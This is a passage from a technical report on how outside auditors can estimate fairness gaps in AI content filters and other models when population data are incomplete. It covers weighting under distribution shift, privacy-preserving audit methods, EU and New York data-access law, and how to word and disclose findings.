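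Intervals that ignored the differences between sites contained the result too rarely. Intervals from entropy balancing and from a doubly robust method also contained it too rarely, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment. Weighting did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the truth, and its intervals did not account for the uncertainty that remained after weighting.

However, the differences that the researchers could measure gave a useful indication of the size of those they could not. They summarised the measured shift as

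t = √( (1/L) · Σ [(target mean − source mean) / source standard deviation]² )

with the sum running over the L recorded characteristics. They expressed the remaining shift on a comparable scale, dividing the error left after adjustment by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics do not explain. Most of the time, the remaining shift was smaller than t. The researchers therefore used the interval

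weighted estimate ± t · s

where s is that standard deviation. It reached 95% coverage in most cases and was much narrower than intervals based on the worst case.

An auditor can calculate t from separate margins because t uses only averages. In the raking example, group 1 was 20% of the sample and 30% of the population, and older people were 45% of the sample and 50% of the population. This gives t = 0.19. The standard deviation s is 0.31, so the interval around the overall error rate of 12.4% extends about 5.8 points each way. With sampling error alone, it would extend 2.2 points each way. To calculate an interval for the gap between two groups, the auditor would need t for each group, which requires the age mix within each group.

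Using this interval would be risky in most audits. Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to studies whose organisers tried to do the same thing and differed by accident. They say the pattern may fail if, for example, one study samples university students and another samples middle-aged people. An auditor who recruits equal numbers from each cell has decided how far the sample's group and age shares are from the population's, so t measures the recruitment plan and is a poor guide to hidden differences. The interval suits cases where several teams have collected posts by the same procedure and one team wants to predict another's result.

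If the differences between populations really are accidental, it can be better not to remove them completely. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, divide the shift into a systematic part, which they correct with weights, and a random part, which they treat as extra uncertainty. For purely random shifts, their estimate is

average of (outcome − prediction) in the source + α · average prediction in the source + (1 − α) · average prediction in the target

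Setting α = 1 gives the source's unweighted average, and setting α = 0 adjusts fully for the target's characteristics. In the raking example, the overall error rate is 11.0% without weights and 12.4% with them, so α = 0.5 would give 11.7%. On three multi-site datasets, including census data on income in different states, the paper's methods had smaller average squared errors than ordinary weighting. An auditor whose sample contains far too many young people knows that the imbalance is not due to chance, and should correct for age in full.

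The results of these experiments apply only partly to AI audits. Job training depends on local staff and employers, whereas a content filter treats the same text the same way everywhere, so an audit avoids one large source of variation. But the experiments compare sites using differences between randomly assigned groups, which gives those comparisons a firmer basis than an audit has when it measures the gap between Black and White authors, who are not randomly assigned.

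### Income models in different states

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem with prediction models. When a model's error rate differs between two populations, the difference has two parts:

Σₓ [qₜ(x) − qₛ(x)]·rₛ(x) + Σₓ qₜ(x)·[rₜ(x) − rₛ(x)]

Here q(x) is the share of people with characteristics x, r(x) is their error rate, and the subscripts stand for source and target. The first sum comes from covariate shift, meaning a difference in the mix of people. The second arises when the transport condition fails, and weighting does not correct it. In the earlier dialect example, the filter's false positive rate for Black authors was 15% in the sample and 8.4% in the country. Weighting by age removed 4.2 percentage points of the difference and left the other 2.4.

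Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate both parts when labels are available from both populations. They compare error rates only for kinds of people who occur in both populations. An average over everyone can still hide a change that matters for fairness. If the second part is +3 points for one group and −3 for another of the same size, it averages to zero, but the measured gap between the groups is wrong by 6 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for subgroups in which either part is large. The user must set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum change to search for beforehand.

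Much of this research uses folktables, a software package that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Retiring Adult*. It turns US census microdata into prediction tasks, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues trained income models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the 49 other states. They measured each model's accuracy and the difference between the shares of White and Black people it predicted to have high incomes. Both varied substantially, in directions that could not be predicted from the home state. A model adjusted to remove the racial difference in one state could still show one in another.

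Changing the year mattered much less than changing the place. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the difference between racial groups hardly changed. If this holds for other systems, an audit of an unchanged model could remain useful for several years in the same country, though probably not for a platform whose users are changing quickly.

Ding and colleagues did not weight their results, so they measured the problem but not how well weighting corrects it. Weighting could not have solved all of it, because New York and South Dakota differ both in people's characteristics and in how those characteristics relate to income, according to *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024). For example, people with the same job and education may earn more than $50,000 in New York but less in South Dakota. A model trained in New York would then make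 more mistakes about such people in South Dakota, however the results were weighted.

Calculated limits on how far a fairness gap can move did better. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compares such limits with the actual changes across states and between 2014 and 2018. The limits held approximately, even though the data only approximately met their assumptions. The content filter has an advantage over the income models because the auditor's readers can apply the same definition of "harmless" to every post, but the mix of posts within a cell can still change.

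### Medical models in new hospitals

A fairness result from one population can fail to hold in another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from an American telemedicine service. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

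Weighting the American cases to match the ages and sexes of the Colombian patients would have done little to help predict this. Age weights cancel out of a gap between age groups, just as race weights cancel out of a racial gap, and the two datasets already had similar proportions of men and women.

Schrouff and colleagues used weights to find out what had changed between the American and Colombian datasets. After balancing the two on age and sex, they found that three of 27 medical conditions were not equally common in both. They then balanced on the condition as well and found that the images still differed. For example, older women with the same diagnosis had a median of three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data. An auditor with a small labelled sample from the target could use weighting in the same way. If the error rates still differ after weighting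 by more than chance would explain, the transport condition has failed.

Their second model predicted whether patients in intensive care would stay more than three days. They trained it on data from a Boston hospital's general units and tested it in the same hospital's heart units. The difference in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the heart units. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively accurate for them in the heart units. An auditor who reported only the size of the largest age gap would have missed this change.

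### Language models and missing information

Tests of language models are harder to arrange because there is often no true answer to compare with. HUMAINE can weight people's preferences to population figures, but nobody knows the correct national ranking of chatbots. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, avoided this difficulty by simulating the data. They gave descriptions of two invented patients to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked which patient should have priority. Some fields determined a patient's risk, while two others differed between groups but had no effect on risk. The descriptions did not include the patient's group.

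The researchers changed one patient's group-linked fields to the values that patient would have had in the other group. With neutral field names, this changed the model's probability of choosing the patient by 13.9 percentage points, though it should have made no difference. They then repeated the measurement with audits that each had one fault, and corrected the results with weights where they could. The table shows how much each audit understated the effect.

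| Fault in the audit | Error | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Both group-linked fields missing | 13.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Different names for the same fields | 8.3 points | Not applicable |
| One group-linked field missing | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Wrong mix of patients | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |

The first two errors are 5.3 and 3.1 times as large as the last, which is the only one that weighting is designed to correct. It is unclear whether weighting corrected even that one, because the 95% interval for the remaining error (−4.6 to 8.2 points) is consistent with both a full correction and none. Wu and Xiao also knew the exact weights because they had created the population, an advantage that no census-weighted audit has.

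The ratios depend on the researchers' choices. An audit without the group-linked fields cannot detect reliance on them, so its error has to be about as large as the whole effect. The last error depends on how much the audit's mix of patients differed from the intended population's. The audit had equal numbers of patients with small, medium and large values in the group-linked fields, while the intended population had them in the proportions 1:2:4. A greater difference would probably have produced a larger error and smaller ratios. Also, the experiment measured how much one model relied on certain fields, not a gap in error rates.

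The order of priorities still makes sense for an auditor, because no weight can restore information that the system never received. If a content filter reads the author's profile as well as the post, an audit that sends only the text will miss any bias that comes from the profile. Small changes in presentation can matter too. In a version with twelve fields, Wu and Xiao showed Sonnet the same categories either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Switching the group-linked fields changed Sonnet's choices by 8.6 points when the categories were shown as levels. When they were shown as codes, the change was −1.5 points, which is consistent with zero.

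Language models can also give different answers to the same question. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a test measured reliance at 29.3 points, and two later runs gave 19.7 and 22.7. Those differences are larger than the error from the wrong mix of patients, so an auditor should repeat the queries before spending much effort on the weights.

### How to test a gap weighted from margins

None of these studies compares a racial gap weighted from separate margins with the true gap. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It divides each characteristic into ten bands and uses entropy balancing to match the target's share in every band. It also matches the distribution of the model's predictions. It reports estimates of the target error 30–70% better than those of competing methods.

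But their method estimates overall error, and it requires running the model on individual records from the target population. Their theory guarantees a good estimate if some model works well in both populations and the matched features can reproduce every pattern of disagreement between candidate models. Separate bands cannot reproduce patterns that depend on combinations of characteristics, so the researchers use them as an approximation. As with raking, the approximation may be good enough for overall error but not for a racial gap.

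Census microdata could supply a direct test, because they contain the characteristics, the true outcome and the full cross-tabulation for every state. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train an income model and make no further changes to it.
2. Choose one state as the source and another as the target, and calculate the true gap in error rates between Black and White people in the target.
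3. Hide the target's individual records, keeping only the separate margins for race, age, sex and education.
4. Rake the source records to those margins and calculate the gap.
5. Weight the source records again, this time to the target's full cross-tabulation, and calculate the gap.

The difference between the results of steps 4 and 5 is the error from having only the margins instead of the full cross-tabulation. Apart from chance, the difference between step 5 and the truth arises because the transport condition fails, meaning that people with the same characteristics have different error rates in the two states. If the raked gap is 5.5 points, the cross-tabulation gives 7.6, and the true gap is 9.0, then raking is 3.5 points too low. Of that error, 2.1 points come from the missing table and, ignoring chance, 1.4 from the difference between the states.

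The folktables package has plenty of data for such a test. It covers 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, which makes 255 datasets for each task. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains changes in models' predictions, counts 32,385 possible pairs and uses 50 of them, chosen at random, for each of five tasks. A weighting test could use each pair twice, once with each dataset as the source. However, many of the pairs would be useless for measuring racial gaps. The South Dakota income data used in the comparison with New York contain only 4,899 people, and in a state with few Black residents, random variation would obscure the gap.

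The researcher should also draw biased samples from the target state itself. If selection depends only on the variables in the weights, the transport condition holds by design, and any error beyond chance must come from the margins. Some samples should satisfy raking's assumption that age and race do not interact in who joins, and others should violate it, including some with equal numbers in every cell. For each kind of sample, the researcher could report the raked gap's typical error, how often the gap has the wrong sign, and how often the linear-programming bounds contain the true gap.

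Auditors could then compare their own sample with the most similar case. The results would probably overstate how well weighting works for a content filter, because an income model uses a few characteristics that the census records, while a filter's output depends on the wording of each post.

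## What to ask the platform for and how to word the finding

A platform could easily supply some of the information an outside auditor lacks. In the raking example, the gap could be anywhere between −2.1 and 22.1 percentage points because the auditor didn't know what share of group 1 was older. A platform that knows its users' ages and groups could state that share without revealing anything about an individual. Its figures describe its users, so they help only an auditor whose claim is about users rather than residents. The table lists five possible requests, starting with the one that discloses the least.

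| Request | What it repairs | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tabulation of users | The missing age mix within each group | The platform's counts and group labels |
| Weights computed by the platform | The same, and part of the transport condition if the weights reflect topic or style | That the filter's decisions did not influence the weights |
| Results computed inside the platform | The missing table, overlap and the transport condition | That the platform ran the real system on all its users |
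| Private synthetic data | The same, if the artificial records preserve the right tables | The platform's choice of records and its method of imitating them |
| Supervised access to real records | The same, and the auditor can check the true labels | That the records are complete |

### A table of users, or a set of weights

Privacy is a weak reason to refuse the cross-tabulation. The platform can add random noise that satisfies *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any output, to at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε protects people better. If the table counts each person once, the noise needs to change each cell's count by about 1/ε people on average. Suppose the platform has 100,000 users, 30,000 of them in group 1, and chooses a strict ε of 0.1. The noise then changes each count by about 10 people on average,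 which typically shifts the older share of group 1 by about 0.03 percentage points and the gap by less than 0.01.

A bigger obstacle is that a platform may never have asked its users about race. It could ask a random sample of them their race and age. If 300 members of group 1 answered, the auditor would know the share of the group that is older to within about 5.5 points, and that uncertainty would move the gap by only about 1.3 points either way. This assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. The Delphi-Facebook survey badly overestimated vaccination even though its weights came partly from the platform.

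An auditor can also send the platform the labelled sample and ask for a weight for each record. The platform could account for things a census doesn't cover, such as how often people post and what they post about. But it also knows which posts its filter flags. It could halve the weight of every wrongly flagged post and raise the others slightly, which would cut the measured error rate from 10% to 5% without changing any demographic total. The auditor can prevent this by sending the authors' characteristics without the posts, but then the platform can't match topic or style.

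### Results computed inside the platform

The platform can run the system on its users' data and report a *confusion matrix* for each group, instead of describing the users. The matrix counts the correct and incorrect decisions among actual positives and actual negatives. With these counts, the auditor needs no sample or population figures.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a case where confusion matrices were enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only these matrices and could not query the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

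A content filter is harder to audit this way because someone has to decide which posts are harmless. If the platform's own moderators decide, the audit measures whether the filter matches the company's judgment. Selection rates avoid this problem, but they also depend on how many toxic posts each group writes.

Encryption can help when one organization holds the data on race and another holds the system's decisions. With *secure multi-party computation*, a platform and a statistics office, for example, could calculate the counts together without either seeing the other's records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that earlier work on private audits focused on protecting the auditor's queries rather than the platform's data. Encryption also does not prove that the platform entered all its records, or the right ones.

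### Synthetic records and P2NIA

An auditor of the California income model who used data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have reached the wrong verdict. The true gap between the sexes was 0.01, and estimates from another state's data were off by 0.13 on average.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that this kind of error can be as large as the total variation distance between the two populations. Their proof uses a model whose predictions depend on one extra yes-or-no characteristic. The model treats both groups alike among people without the characteristic, but among people who have it, the model gives a positive prediction to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Suppose none of the platform's users have the characteristic, but 10% of the auditor's sample do. The auditor then measures a gap of 10 percentage points, even though there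 is no gap among the platform's users.

Their solution is P2NIA, short for Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing:

1. The auditor tells the platform how many records to supply and which protected attribute the audit concerns.
2. The platform runs its model on some of its own data. Each record now contains a person's characteristics, the true outcome and the prediction.
3. The platform either adds noise to these records or trains a generator to imitate them.
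4. It produces the requested number of noisy or artificial records.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap from these records without querying the model.

If the platform chooses to add noise, it changes some entries at random. At ε = 1, for example, it keeps a yes-or-no entry with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and reverses it otherwise. If 20% of the true entries are "yes", about 36% of the released ones will be. An auditor who knows the 73% probability can calculate the true share from the released one.

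If the platform uses a generator to produce artificial records, the researchers have it preserve the joint table of group, true outcome and prediction, along with 12 randomly chosen two-way tables. All three of their fairness measures depend only on that joint table. With yes-or-no variables, the table contains eight counts, so a platform could publish those with noise added instead of generating records. To measure a within-cell gap, the auditor also needs age in the table, and should name the adjustment variables in step 1.

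P2NIA generally came closer to the true gap than the researchers' black-box audit, but that audit drew each characteristic evenly from its possible values, as if 90-year-olds were as common as 30-year-olds. An audit weighted to census figures would have been a stronger baseline. Most of the comparisons also used ε = 10, a privacy setting at which one person's data could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. The estimates became less accurate with stronger privacy protection.

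The platform controls steps two through five, and the researchers acknowledge that manipulative platforms can obstruct an audit. An auditor could send some of the released records to the live system and compare its predictions with the ones the platform supplied, although noise would explain some of the differences.

### Which kinds of access give accurate audits

Zaccour and colleagues tested several kinds of auditor access on two American datasets. One model predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers measured each model's racial gap on records set aside for auditing and calculated a 95% interval around it. Then they gave a simulated auditor less or worse data and counted how often the results fell inside that interval. They also created versions with a large racial gap,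 so the table gives ranges.

| What the auditor received | Results inside the reference interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy confusion matrices from all the audit records, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Real records, but only 30% of them | 64–72% |
| Real records, with 1% of the most important values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% |
| Synthetic records from three generators | 0–7% |

The noisy counts did best because the noise was small compared with counts in the thousands. They became less reliable with small samples or very strict privacy settings.

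Sample size was a serious limitation with real records. When the true racial gap was 7 points, more than 10% of results from samples of 1,000 people had the wrong sign. Ordinary sampling error would reverse the sign only about 1% of the time, so the researchers' extra resampling probably explains part of the higher rate. Leaving out important inputs can also mislead an auditor who queries the model, because it made large gaps look smaller.

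Auditors without access to the model can try to build a copy of it. With the same number of audit records, querying the copy worked about as well as querying the original, but only because the researchers knew the model's type and settings. Building the copy also requires data. In the parole example, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records.

The synthetic data consistently understated racial gaps. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, showed the groups as equal whether the true gap was small or large. This seems to contradict the P2NIA results, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues specified which table their generators had to preserve, while Zaccour and colleagues used general-purpose generators. An auditor who is offered synthetic data should therefore ask whether the generator preserved the table of group, adjustment variables, true label and prediction. The data are not worth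 using if the platform can't answer.

The simulated auditors always had records from the right population, so the study does not measure the error from auditing the wrong population. For example, a large, complete sample of Californians would have passed these tests and still produced the wrong result for Utah.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend noisy counts for routine publication, but not as a replacement for individual records, which an auditor needs to find out why a gap exists. Under supervised access, the auditor analyses real records on a controlled computer system and takes away only the results. For the content filter, human readers could use that system to label a random selection of users' posts. Comparing those posts cell by cell with the auditor's own sample would also test the transport condition directly.

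### What the law provides in late 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a legal route to supervised access. Article 40 obliges very large platforms and search engines to share data with *vetted researchers* who study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A service is very large if at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use it each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine.

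*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. They can ask for data including users' profile information, details of moderation systems and archives of moderated posts. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide and can require researchers to work in a secure environment. Commercial grounds don't automatically entitle a platform to refuse, but it can object that the data don't exist. Researchers may therefore get a table of age by sex under Article 40 but not one of age by race.

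So far the route has been hard to use. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their application for TikTok data about political content and the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven requirements. The regulator found too little detail on data security and on why the team needed the data. The team also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

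Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any application for non-public data by 16 September, according to a conference talk Katrin Weller gave that day, which Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. So an auditor with a deadline should not rely on Article 40. Applicants have to show that the data are necessary and proportionate, so a request for one table of counts should be easier to justify than a request for users' posts.

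A second EU law affects whether a company may use data on race to look for bias. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The AI Act's new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Companies that deploy those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may do so if the bias could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This second permission would probably cover a content filter, but it does not require anyone to look for bias.

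The company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The results of Zaccour and colleagues would help it show this. It must also delete the sensitive data afterwards and keep them from all other parties. Article 4a therefore gives an outside auditor no right to see the records. The auditor can still ask the company to do the calculation and release counts for each group, which appears compatible with the ban on sharing personal data.

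New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly audits of hiring tools, lets auditors use test data when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data. Either a census-weighted or an unweighted sample could qualify as test data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, adds that the summary must give impact ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

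### Wording three findings

Suppose the auditor gets no help from the platform but has the census table of age by race. The report on the content filter could say:

> The filter would wrongly flag an estimated 10.8% of harmless posts by Black adults in this country in 2026 and 5.7% of those by White adults, counting each adult once. The gap is 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 9.0). The estimate does not describe the platform's users. It uses 800 harmless posts, weighted to the census table of age by race, and assumes that these posts resemble other harmless posts by adults of the same race and age.

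The finding uses "would" because many of these adults have never used the platform. The report should also say how wrong the assumption would have to be to erase the gap. Here, error rates would have to be about 2.6 points lower than measured for Black authors in both age bands and 2.6 points higher for White authors.

If the auditor has only separate margins, as in the raking example, the finding is a range:

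> Official figures do not break down each group by age, so the filter's false positive rate could be anywhere from 2.1 percentage points lower to 22.1 points higher for group 1 than for group 0. Sampling error widens this range to between 7.6 points lower and 35.0 points higher. The data therefore do not show which group the filter wrongly flags more often overall. If both groups had the population's mix of ages, the rate for group 1 would be 10.0 points higher (95% interval 2.9 to 17.1). These figures assume that the sampled posts resemble other harmless posts by people of the same group and age.

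The 10-point figure is worth including because it requires only the margin for age. The raked estimate of 5.5 points is optional. An auditor who reports it should state raking's assumption about who joined the sample and put the estimate after the range, because readers are likely to quote it alone if it comes first.

Sometimes a cell is empty, or the auditor has no good reason to think that the posts resemble anyone else's. The finding should then stay within the sample:

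> In this sample, the filter wrongly flagged 60 of 400 harmless posts by Black authors and 30 of 400 by White authors. The authors joined the sample by answering an online advertisement, so these results do not estimate the gap among the country's residents or the platform's users.

This version has no confidence interval, because the auditor knows what the filter did with these 800 posts and makes no claim about other posts. It may still persuade a regulator to ask the platform for better data. None of the three findings would support a headline such as "Filter discriminates against Black users".

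### What each report should disclose

Tomar's experiments show why a published figure needs a baseline. Tomar simulated audits that recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer, and hid some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. When Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%, so the 37.3% alone is not evidence that missing labels did serious damage. The reruns also drew different records, so the 53.8% includes sampling error as well as randomness in the methods.

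Tomar derives nine disclosures from such cases. Three describe the candidate methods and how the audit chose between them, which matters little to an auditor testing a single system. The other six still apply. The auditor should report how much the results vary between reruns, how many people's groups are unknown, and whether some groups have more missing answers than others. The report should also give results for combinations such as Black women and identify the worst-off combination, with its accuracy and how often a different one is worst off in a rerun. In the running example, young Black authors are worst off, but young White authors would be worst off instead in about 3% of repeated samples.

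Tomar kept all the labels for measuring the gaps, so the experiments do not show how missing labels distort a measured gap. An auditor can calculate the limits of that distortion. Suppose the content-filter sample had included 40 more harmless posts by authors who declined to give their race, and the filter had flagged 6 of them. If the 6 flagged posts were by Black authors and the other 34 by White authors, the unweighted gap would be 9.3 points. If the 6 were by White authors and the 34 by Black authors, it would be 5.0 points. Leaving these people out and reporting only the 7.5-point gap would hide that uncertainty.

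| What to disclose | Gap among residents | Range of gaps | Sample only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, date and what counts once | Yes | Yes | How people joined the sample |
| System version, interface and query dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who labelled the posts, and by what rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posts and errors in each cell, and missing answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official tables, with their dates and coverage | Yes | Yes, and which table is missing | No |
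| Weights and effective sample size for each group | Yes | Only with a raked estimate | No |
| Evidence for the transport condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assumptions that narrow the range | No | Yes | No |
| Help from the platform, and what the auditor could check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The counts for each cell are the most useful item for later readers. If someone obtains a better population table, they can multiply its shares by the published error rates and calculate a new gap without collecting more posts, provided the system has not changed.
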